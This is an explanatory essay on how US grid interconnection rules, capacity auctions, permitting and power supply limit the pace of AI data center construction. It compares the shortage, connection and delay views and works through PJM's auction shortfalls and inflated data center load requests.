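# How energy policy and permitting set the pace of the AI buildout

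## How a data center gets electricity and who decides

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train, test and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Each one needs a site, a connection to the grid, and enough power plants somewhere on that grid to supply it. In the United States, different authorities control each of these, and how quickly they act helps determine how fast AI companies can add computing capacity, or compute.

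The AI chips that major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) of electricity in total, according to the research group Epoch AI. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and New York State's demand peaks at around 31 GW. Chip sales have continued, so the total must now be higher. In July, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave only a rough figure of "tens of gigawatts".

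The largest single site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was second with about 946 MW, after ranking first in September. This order is uncertain because the two estimates differ by only about 10%, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 still ranked first by computing capacity in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

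### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A campus that draws 1 GW for an hour uses 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. If it draws that much all the time, it uses 24 GWh a day and 8,760 GWh a year. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's use at around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so the campus uses as much electricity as roughly 830,000 homes.

Most of the difficulty in connecting data centers concerns power. Lines and plants have to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year, so many sit idle the rest of the time. On the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

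A data center's measured power also depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the main AI chips take only about 40 percent of the total. The rest goes to the servers around them, networking, cooling and power distribution. To cover this other equipment, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' combined rated power, about 12 GW, by 2.5 to reach 30 GW.

The site rankings use IT power, which covers all the computing hardware but not the cooling. To estimate a facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. A campus with a 1 GW connection therefore has roughly 710 to 830 MW for computing hardware, including about 400 MW for the chips themselves. With those default multipliers, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW in total and Colossus 2 about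 1,320 MW, so Colossus 2 would rank above New Carlisle by total power even though it ranks below it by IT power.

Power plants also have two sizes. Maximum output is the most a plant can produce, and accredited capacity is the part of that output a grid operator counts on when supply is tightest. The gap is very large for some types of plant in the ratings for the next auction at PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* credit nuclear plants with 96 percent of their maximum output and combined-cycle gas plants, which reuse their exhaust heat, with 75 percent. Simple gas turbines get 59 percent, onshore wind gets 37 percent, and solar panels that track the sun get 7 percent.

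Supplying 1 GW of accredited capacity takes about 1.04 GW of nuclear, 1.33 GW of combined-cycle gas, 2.7 GW of wind or just over 14 GW of solar. Those solar farms would produce a lot of energy over a year, but PJM can't rely on them when supply is tightest. The ratings also change. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* still gave simple gas turbines 67 percent and tracking solar 10 percent. Anyone comparing announced power plants with new demand has to convert the plants' gigawatts to accredited capacity first.

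### Utilities, grid operators and capacity auctions

A utility owns the local wires and usually sells power to homes and businesses. In some states it also owns the power plants, while in others independent companies own most of them and sell into a wholesale market. Over much of the country, a grid operator runs both that market and the high-voltage grid, without owning the lines. PJM does this for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. A grid operator takes offers from the plants, uses the cheapest first as far as the lines allow, and pays every plant the price of the last one needed.

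Energy sales alone may not keep enough plants in business for the rare hours of extreme demand, partly because regulators cap prices in those hours. PJM therefore also pays plants to commit to being available, and it sets the payment in a capacity auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve margin, and buys accredited capacity toward the total. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years ahead, which gives developers some time to build. It held the latest one, in July 2026, only about 23 months ahead, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

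PJM (2026) announced that its capacity price in July reached the permitted maximum of $325 per megawatt per day. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant, at the 78 percent rating that applied then, would earn about $92 million a year from this on top of its energy sales. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, with a reserve margin of 14.7 percent against a target of 20 percent. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new plants and expansions. PJM will therefore run with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though they are not certain. Texas has no capacity payments and instead lets energy prices rise much higher in hours when power is scarce.

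### From a plot of land to a live connection

The developer of an imagined 1 GW campus in PJM's territory cares most about what the industry calls speed to power, the time from requesting electricity to receiving it. Constructing the building is rarely the main cause of delay. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the engineering literature, gives 18 to 36 months for constructing a data center and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. It lists the time from planning to connection as seven years in Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. Several of the steps overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their durations.

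**Land and zoning.** The developer secures a site, and the county or city decides whether its zoning allows a data center there. This may take months on land already zoned for industry, but a contested rezoning can take years or end the project. The range is too wide for a typical figure to be useful. Local bodies can also restrict data centers in other ways. Song and colleagues note that in 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

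The developer asks the utility for service, and the utility's engineers do a load study. They add the new demand to a computer model of the grid at its busiest and look for lines or substations that would overload. They then give the developer a list of upgrades, a cost and a date, and the developer decides whether to go on. The utility approves or refuses the request, though the grid operator does further studies.

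How long this takes varies by utility because each has its own procedure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, regards 60 to 90 days as timely. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission preliminarily found that PJM's rules do not clearly explain how anyone will meet that standard.

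**Network upgrades.** The utility then builds the lines and substations that the study calls for. A major new line usually needs approval from state regulators, and this step accounts for much of the 5 to 10 years. For developers, the delay seems to be a bigger problem than the cost, which they could cover fairly easily. Buckeye, in comments to FERC, said that about 10 GW of growth in Virginia's Dominion zone, most of it from data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $11 to 12 billion that Song and colleagues estimate it costs to build a gigawatt of data center in Virginia.

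**Transformers** step the grid's high voltage down to a level the campus can use. Nobody has to approve the purchase, but manufacturers have long backlogs. Song and colleagues report, from International Energy Agency data, that average lead times for large transformers and for cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and the biggest units now commonly take two years or more. As a result, some finished data centers have had to wait for a connection.

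A data center campus can build its own power plant, as some now do, but most buy from the grid, so someone else has to add the supply. A new gas plant needs a site permit from the state or locality, an air permit from an environmental agency and its own grid connection. According to the American Clean Power Association's *The Cost of No New Clean Power in PJM* (2026), this takes five to seven years from permitting to completion in PJM's region, while new loads can connect in one to two years.

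The association represents wind, solar and storage companies, so it has a reason to emphasize how slow gas is. Its figure for new loads, one to two years, is also much shorter than the seven years that Song and colleagues give for Virginia, but the two probably measure different things. The shorter figure is plausible for a customer who finds spare room on nearby lines, while the Virginia figure runs from first planning to connection in the largest market they list.

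**Fuel supply.** A gas plant also needs a pipeline with spare capacity. FERC approves new interstate pipelines, and states oversee those that stay within their borders. A short spur to a nearby line can take months, while a new long-distance pipeline can take years.

**Energization.** Finally, the utility and the data center test the connection, and the site must meet the grid's technical rules before full service begins. This usually takes weeks or months, unless a test goes wrong. Demand then rises in stages as the operator installs more chips. Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, limits how fast a large load may change its power draw, normally to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1,000 MW campus would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

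### Two queues that public debate runs together

News reports of a huge backlog in "the interconnection queue" are often about power plants. Data centers wait in a separate queue, which has different rules and is often run by a different organization.

The developer of a power plant applies directly to PJM. PJM groups the applications into cycles and studies each group in three phases, and developers can drop out after each phase. Those who stay pay the full cost of any upgrade that the grid would not have needed without them. Works in Progress puts the median total wait at 55 months for 2023, up from under 20 in 2005.

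A data center's request normally goes to the company that owns the local transmission lines. That company studies the request and adds the necessary upgrades to its local plan. PJM then checks only that these projects don't harm the wider system. Customers throughout the transmission owner's zone share the cost of local upgrades, so other customers may pay for part of a data center's connection. FERC found that PJM's rules contain no study provisions specifically for large loads. FERC would define these as new commercial or industrial customers of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines.

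Confusing the queues leads to bad predictions. If PJM clears its backlog of power plants, the region gains supply, but the campus still has to wait for its substation. A campus can also pass its load study, which tests whether the wires can carry the power, while the region has too few plants to meet peak demand. FERC addressed this risk separately, giving PJM 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation for large loads.

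One argument for joining the two queues is that a plant and a data center close together may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. Southwest Power Pool already has a fast process for plants that serve only a large load no more than two substations away. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM proposed in November 2026 to study plant and large-load requests together in a single one-year review.

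### The division of authority

No single American regulator can approve a data center and its power supply together. The main powers fall out like this:

| Authority | What it decides |
|---|---|
| FERC | Interstate transmission service, wholesale markets (including capacity auctions), interstate gas pipelines |
| State commissions and siting boards | Retail rates and terms, who may sell to retail customers, most siting of power plants and lines |
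| Counties and cities | Zoning and building permits |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses to build and operate reactors |
| Environmental agencies | Air permits, which states mostly issue under federal law, and environmental reviews |

Federal environmental review applies when a project needs federal approval, money or land. A data center on private land with an ordinary utility connection may not need any of these, but the pipeline or reactor that supplies it might.

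The line between FERC's authority and the states' is the hardest to draw, because one flow of electricity involves two transactions. The data center buys power at retail, usually from a utility, and the state regulates that sale. The utility takes transmission service on the data center's behalf, and FERC regulates that service. In its June 2026 order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study such service, because the studies determine which upgrades transmission rates cover. It left the terms of retail sales and the siting and construction of data centers to the states. Texas also regulates wholesale sales inside ERCOT, because they do not count as interstate commerce.

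PJM ran into this boundary within months. It had proposed cutting power during shortages to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

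## Three views on whether electricity limits AI

Almost everyone who writes about AI and electricity agrees that data centers are waiting for power, but they disagree about why and how much it matters. Some think the United States is building too few power plants, so a lack of electricity will limit the size of its AI industry (the shortage view). Others think most of the electricity already exists, but the rules for connecting to the grid keep data centers from using it (the connection view). Still others expect AI companies to accept some delay and extra expense to get power (the delay view).

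### The shortage view

The case starts from demand, which Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) put at 50 GW or more for the American AI sector by 2028. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based this figure on outside forecasts. The RAND Corporation had projected 117 GW worldwide for that year, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, which implies a little under 58 GW for the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast 56 GW in the United States for computing hardware alone. At least one earlier forecast was far too low. Made in 2023, it put AI's worldwide power demand at 14 to 19 GW in 2028, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW.

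Much of the 50 GW would go to frontier training runs, which produce the most compute-intensive models of their time. Anthropic expected a single run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. At 5 GW each, four or five American companies at the frontier would need 20 to 25 GW, concentrated at a few sites.

Anthropic then calculated that a site needed its approvals by 2026 to be ready in 2028, because construction could take up to two years. But new transmission lines had been taking more than ten years on average, power plants typically waited four to six years for a connection, and some grid equipment took about three years to arrive. Anthropic concluded that the country was "not on track".

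In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which explains how the United States could keep adding power plants and still end up with no spare capacity. The maximum output of American plants grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but wind and solar replaced coal plants over the same years. At the time, the grid operator PJM credited coal with 84 percent of its maximum output, onshore wind with 34 percent and solar with 13 percent. CSIS applied those ratings to the whole country, a method it admits is rough, and found that accredited capacity, the total output credited this way, had stagnated and may even have fallen.

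That did little harm while demand was flat. Now, CSIS argues, every new gigawatt of data center needs a new gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region, and new plants have to replace retiring ones before they can meet new demand. Gas was the best large source in the short run, but turbine makers had orders past 2028. A developer who ordered a turbine in early 2025 would probably not have a working plant until 2030 or later. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, some data centers faced waits of up to seven years.

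CSIS also reported that the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had. *AI's bottleneck is power*, by ruima, quotes an interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company was short of power rather than chips.

In an October 2025 submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) urged the government to close an "electron gap" with China by building 100 GW of new capacity a year. China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity*. Both figures count maximum output, which CSIS considers a deceptive way to measure a grid.

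None of the three thinks a cap is inevitable. Anthropic rejects the idea that the United States can't build enough, and CSIS considers the engineering fairly easy. They are predicting what will happen if policy and investment don't change. Their argument needs four premises:

1. American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028, and considerably more after that.
2. The grid has almost no spare accredited capacity, so new data centers need new power plants.
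3. Under present rules and supply chains, plants and lines will arrive too slowly.
4. Frontier training needs several gigawatts at single sites, so a shortage would hold back the most capable models as well as the use of existing ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in this argument, since they need enormous amounts of power and want the government's help getting it. OpenAI was planning nearly 7 GW of new sites in four states when it asked for the 100 GW target. CSIS acknowledges OpenAI's funding at the end of its report, so its agreement with OpenAI shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The companies do know their own plans better than outsiders can. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Anthropic has since listed access to power as a major business risk in its prospectus for a stock market listing. But I give this little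 weight, because a prospectus lists nearly everything that might go wrong.

*Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs, and *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extended it to the next decade. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, took a projection that American AI data centers would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and noted that the same pace would take them to 500 GW by 2035. The 5 GW starting figure looks too low beside Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW worldwide, so the tenfold growth rate is doubtful. Horton's point that long lead times require investment now in plants for the 2030s is sounder.

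### The connection view

*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026), by power market analyst Chris Gillett, is the fullest statement of this view. Gillett argues that two features of the connection rules keep newcomers from using the capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. The magazine's newsletter reissued the article as *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

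Developers file speculative and duplicate requests to connect power plants to the grid, because joining the queue costs very little and operators take requests in order of arrival. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to restudy the projects behind it, because the earlier studies assumed grid upgrades that nobody will now build. In an extreme case, a restudy raised a wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track group, on the theory that developers would bid the most for projects that are the most valuable and most likely to be built.

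If that is right, the queue causes part of the shortage. PJM's capacity auction cost electricity suppliers $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to connect. By the essay's estimate, the auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of those projects had been connected.

The other feature is the expectation of full power at all hours. Texas lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to shut off when the lines are full. The Works in Progress essay proposes a similar option for data centers. They would connect early on non-firm service, which lets the grid operator cut their supply when the system is strained. During those hours they would run on batteries or generators. The essay cites a study that found room for 76 GW of new demand across most of the country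 if new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year.

The 22 hours equal 0.25 percent of a year's electricity use. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), which uses the same 76 GW figure, explains that the cuts would mostly be partial and would spread over about 85 hours, with data centers losing about a quarter of their power on average. Partial cuts are easier on the equipment than a full disconnection, but they mean interruptions on more days.

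The connection view adds three premises:

5. Outside a small number of peak hours, the existing grid can carry tens of gigawatts of new demand.
6. Connection rules cause most of the delay, and regulators can change them faster than companies can build the missing plants and lines.
7. Data centers will accept occasional cuts in exchange for an earlier connection.

Premises 2 and 5 may both be true, because CSIS describes the hours of highest demand and Works in Progress mostly describes the rest. A data center that requires full power in August faces the shortage CSIS describes, while one that can run on batteries for a few hours may not, so much depends on premise 7. The seven-year wait in Northern Virginia doesn't settle the matter, because it could result from too few power plants, too few power lines or slow studies.

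Gillett proposes auctions and prices that rise further when power is scarce. A market analyst might be expected to favor these remedies, and some firms in that business would gain from them. The essay gives Gillett's own views, not an employer's. Gillett also concedes a good deal to the shortage view, including a Texas forecast that the grid won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

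### The delay view

Epoch AI points out that real electricity prices barely rose during the decades when American power capacity barely grew, which suggests that people did not want much more power. That would make the slow growth weak evidence of how fast the country could build if someone were willing to pay.

AI companies should be very willing to pay more for power, because the chips in current frontier data centers cost roughly ten times as much as the power. Tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by about 18 percent. The percentage increase would be smaller if buildings and other equipment were included.

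A rough check with other figures gives a similar result. At the average household rate of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a campus drawing 1 GW all year would cost about $1.4 billion, or $4.2 billion if the price tripled. Liu reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, estimates that delaying a site of that size by one quarter would lose about $10 billion in revenue.

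Epoch AI then asks whether supply could meet 100 GW of American AI demand by 2030, which is above its own range of 30 to 80 GW. The main sources look like this:

| Source | Epoch AI's estimate | A more cautious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines made worldwide by 2030 | 40 to 80 GW if American buyers keep their present 20 to 40 percent share, or about 24 to 60 GW at PJM's latest ratings |
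| Solar | 200 GW built over five years, counted as 40 GW | 14 GW at PJM's latest rating |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW for a 0.25 percent cut in annual use, 126 GW for 1 percent | Nobody has tried it at this scale |

PJM's ratings don't apply everywhere, and AI companies could outbid other turbine buyers or build solar farms and batteries off the grid. Even so, on these figures gas and solar together provide only about 40 to 100 GW, before other customers take any. Epoch AI's total is ample mainly because it includes flexible demand, so the delay view also depends on premise 7. Epoch AI worries that the study behind the 76 GW figure may be too optimistic.

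The essay estimates the delay at "months — but not years". It doesn't derive this from a model, but equipment lead times make it plausible for some sites. Small gas turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, while large combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48. The small turbines can be ready about as soon as the data center, so a company that orders them at the start may lose little time.

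Events since then have mostly supported the case. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that Microsoft had signed deals for more than 5 GW of on-site generation during the year, and that Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, was installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus. SemiAnalysis' *US grid constraints* found that new manufacturers had made the turbine backlog much easier to get around than many had feared. This counts against CSIS's expectation that new turbine orders would not be filled until 2030.

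Workers may be harder to find than turbines. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI is developing with partners, had more than 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales that up to 417,000 workers for 100 GW. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. The calculation is crude because crews move on to new sites, but new electricians take time to train even if pay rises.

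The premises of the delay view are:

8. Electricity is a small enough part of the cost that companies will pay several times the usual price.
9. That money will bring enough supply, or free enough existing supply, with a delay of months.
10. Authorities and communities won't refuse projects so widely that money can't find another site.
11. Companies can split a training run between sites if no single site has enough power.

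Epoch AI does not state premise 10, but the conclusion depends on it. The group has a less direct stake than the AI companies do, but it publishes many forecasts of growing compute, which a hard limit on power would undermine. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organization's. In July 2026 Ostrovsky made the more guarded claim that American supply will "probably" keep up, though utilities might fail to and shortages could follow.

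### Where the views part

All three camps cite the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at the time, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS treats this as a sign of how scarce power had become, Works in Progress as a stopgap xAI needed because its grid connection was slow, and Epoch AI as proof that a determined company can get around the grid. This one site fits all three views, so settling the disagreement requires looking at broader questions.

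The camps are close on demand. Epoch AI tests its case against 100 GW by 2030, and Anthropic's minimum estimate was 50 GW by 2028. They differ over how much accredited capacity will be available and whether idle off-peak capacity should count toward it (premises 1, 2 and 5). On-site turbines could cover a shortfall of 10 GW, but covering 50 GW or more would require several sources of power to succeed together.

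Changes to connection rules, on-site gas, reactors, solar farms and new lines all take different amounts of time to add supply (premises 3, 6, 7 and 9). Even a large source that arrives in 2035 can't power a data center when it opens in 2028. If the fast routes can add enough power, the delay view is right about this decade, though Horton's worry about the 2030s could still prove correct.

**Political refusal.** Developers can get a turbine by paying three times the price, but paying more doesn't always get them a permit. After local regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large New Mexico data center, Oracle told the developer in September 2026 that it would delay payments if the site missed its 2028 opening, Liu reported. Higher electricity prices could also create more opponents. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in a year, and an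 independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, according to Ostrovsky. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the 2026 elections to push projects into other states, at higher cost and with longer waits. That would fit the delay view as long as enough states remain willing to host them.

**Whether a shortage would reach training.** Epoch AI's trend puts a single training run at 4 to 16 GW by 2030, while the largest American power plant produces around 7 GW. In an October 2025 report, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, though it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The record for computing hardware at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Starting from about 1 GW in November 2026, the largest site would at that pace reach 2 GW in September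 2027 and 4 GW in July 2028, close to what Anthropic said training would need. If growth slows, companies could still give training priority for the power they have, and the shortage would then affect the people and businesses that use the models.

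## How large the US power shortfall could be by 2030

The US grid could have enough power for AI in 2030 or fall well over 100 GW short, depending on whose demand forecast is right. Forecasters also disagree about how much capacity to credit to existing power plants, and they don't all define a shortfall the same way. PJM's region is a useful place to start because PJM publishes all the numbers.

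### One auction worked through

Forecasters calculate a region's headroom for new data centers by taking the accredited capacity expected at the peak and subtracting predicted peak demand and the reserves the region is supposed to hold. If the result is negative, the region has a shortfall.

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) covers the capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027. The forecast peak was 164,579 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). PJM wanted plants with a combined maximum output 20 percent above that, the margin it calculates will limit supply shortages to about one day in ten years. It then converted this total to accredited capacity using the average rating of its fleet, about 77 percent:

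164,579 MW × 1.20 × 0.7717 ≈ 152,400 MW

This requirement is smaller than the peak because most plants can produce more than their accredited capacity on an ordinary summer afternoon.

PJM bought 134,478 MW in the auction. Some utilities arrange their own supply outside it, and they added 11,299 MW:

152,400 − 134,478 − 11,299 = 6,623 MW short

PJM later put the shortfall at 6,517 MW, because it also allows for about 106 MW of demand from customers who automatically use less when prices rise. The auction had never missed its requirement since it began in 2007.

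The reserve margin was 14.4 percent for the PJM auction alone and 14.8 percent with the utilities' own supply. The region was 8,526 MW short, measured in maximum output. Some of the missing capacity existed, but PJM left out about 810 MW because generators offered it above the price cap.

### How easily the result moves

PJM's shortfall is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a 1 percent error in the requirement changes the shortfall by about 1.5 GW, or almost a quarter.

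The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, came out 6,831 MW short. The shortfall barely changed because the requirement rose by 3,613 MW while total accredited supply grew by about 3,400 MW. Higher demand explains only about 1,300 MW of the increase in the requirement. The rest came from a higher average rating for the fleet, which PJM uses to convert its reserve target to accredited capacity. Little of the added supply came from new plants. PJM attributes most of the supply increase in the auction to the higher ratings and to owners offering more of the capacity they already had.

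A single resource's rating can also change a lot from one year to the next. PJM raised its rating for demand response, in which customers commit to using less electricity when supply is tight, from 69 percent for 2026/27 to 92 percent for 2027/28. It did so mainly because customers now had to be available to cut their use at all hours and because PJM changed how it measures their winter demand. The accredited value of the offers rose from about 5.5 GW to 7.3 GW, even though the amount customers offered fell slightly, from 8,020 MW to 7,938 MW.

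Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that PJM still gives its plants too little credit. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to set its requirement and concluded that PJM undercounts the region's reliable capacity by 3.8 GW, equal to 56 percent of the July shortfall. They say PJM doesn't properly account for the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air, or for the protection against freezing that plant owners have added since many plants failed in Winter Storm Elliott in 2022.

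Both effects are real, but their size is harder to establish because the estimate depends on how the protected plants would perform in another storm as bad as Elliott. PJM has good reason to be cautious about their performance. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells access to the rebuilt model.

Changes in demand forecasts have affected the result even more. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of new capacity to fill the July shortfall, with offers due in the fall. FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*), and PJM postponed the purchase. PJM now hopes to start in March 2027 and will recalculate how much capacity it needs (PJM, 2026). Meanwhile, utilities in the region lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data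 center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

If the lower forecasts account for the whole change, a cut of only about 4 percent in the expected peak removed nine-tenths of the shortfall. If Boswall and colleagues are also right, PJM would have a surplus of around 3 GW.

The next auction could still fall short of the supply PJM requires. PJM (2026) scheduled it to open on December 9, for the year from June 2029 to May 2030. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, almost 6 GW higher than in July, and a requirement of 158,712 MW. With the same accredited supply as in July, the region would be about 9.5 GW short, and PJM's lower ratings for gas plants would make the shortfall larger. But PJM published this requirement two months before the news about lower large-load forecasts. If the 2029/30 peak were reduced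 by the same amount, the shortfall would be about 3.5 GW.

PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026), which examined the first shortfall, concluded that demand growth had "temporarily outpaced" infrastructure. Calling the gap temporary may be optimistic, since PJM said in August that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

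### Requests that never become data centers

Utilities revise their forecasts so much because many of the data centers in their queues will never be built. Some developers ask for power before they have a customer, financing or equipment, because land with a grid connection is valuable and they can sell or lease it. Large companies also secure land in several places and drop the sites that don't work out. If a company asks for 1 GW in three places and builds in one of them, the queues contain 3 GW of requests for 1 GW of demand.

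Texas has the most extreme numbers. In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests, over 87 percent of them for data centers, on a grid whose record peak is about 85 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 GW of this as phantom data center demand. By that count, roughly 45 GW is credible, about an eighth of the data center requests.

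By August the requests had reached 474 GW, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT had only 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every check except final approval to connect. They would draw a total of 6.6 GW once fully running, in about five years. The governor had by then ordered an audit of the data center requests, and ERCOT planned to file the audit results on December 10.

Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, to discourage speculative requests. It requires developers to prove that they control their site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow. But total requests still grew by more than 60 GW between April and August, and $100,000 is a tiny fraction of the cost of a 1 GW campus.

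US large-load requests passed 1,000 GW in 2026, about double the total in December 2025 and not far below the maximum output of all American power plants. Forecasters can't multiply these requests by a standard completion rate, because the rate varies with local fees and the number of speculators. Chip production provides a check on these forecasts, since a data center without chips needs little power. Utility Dive reports that projected load growth is far greater than the available chips could support.

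Many power plant projects also fail. In PJM's territory, about 57 GW of projects have finished their grid studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, according to SemiAnalysis. Counting every approved plant would therefore greatly overstate future power supply.

### Whether half of 2026's data centers were late

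According to a count by the research firm Sightline Climate, published by Bloomberg in April 2026, about 12 GW of US data center capacity was due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Within days, other news outlets reported that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or canceled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, make several objections:

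- The 5 GW is much too low. Their satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than that under construction, without counting the projects of other developers.
- Most of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to open in 2026. It consisted of early announcements, which SemiAnalysis places in 2028 or later.
- Their own forecast for the end of 2026 had barely moved in six months. It changed by about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5 percent for those that developers build to lease.

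One of their examples is Data City, a Texas project announced at 5 GW, with 300 MW due in 2026. They found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the developer's website besides a contact button. Another Texas project, Cloudburst, was announced at 1.2 GW. Its developer planned to open only 50 MW in 2026, but some public trackers forecast the full 1.2 GW for that year.

The disagreement about timing is mainly about what counts as late. If a project's 2026 date was never realistic, it's late by the developer's schedule but not for anyone who expected it in 2028. Sightline's figures, as Bloomberg reported them, show that work hadn't started on the other 7 GW, which makes a 2026 opening very unlikely for a large site. They don't show that developers canceled those projects.

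SemiAnalysis has the stronger case on how much was under construction because it checked satellite images. The stability of its forecast is weaker evidence, since a stable forecast can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis also sells its data center model, so it has a commercial reason to attack rival counts.

Some of the delays were real. The developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. SemiAnalysis now expects Oracle's New Mexico campus, which still lacks its gas pipeline, to get its first power in 2029.

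The year isn't over, so there is no full count yet of what opened in 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 together had about 2 GW of computing hardware by November, including some that opened before 2026. The best-funded projects are getting built, but these two sites aren't enough to show whether the year's total will be closer to 5, 12 or 21 GW (SemiAnalysis forecast 21). In Texas, the 17 loads planned for connection late in the year were still waiting for approval in August, and the audit was still to come.

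### The national estimates

In an influential early estimate from December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers' electricity use had doubled between 2018 and 2023, to 4.4 percent of the national total, or an average of about 20 GW. Based on expected chip sales, it could more than double again in about five years. These findings are summarized in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, and Epoch AI. EPRI's own estimate, which covers only AI data centers, is 5 GW in August 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030.

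SemiAnalysis expects far more. In June 2026 it forecast a buildout "going from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The 84 GW could be either the amount added in 2030 or the running total since 2026, but only the annual reading fits its other numbers. If 84 GW were the running total, only 63 GW would open from 2027 to 2030, or about 16 GW a year. SemiAnalysis also expects data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029, far more than they would need if they were adding only 16 GW a year.

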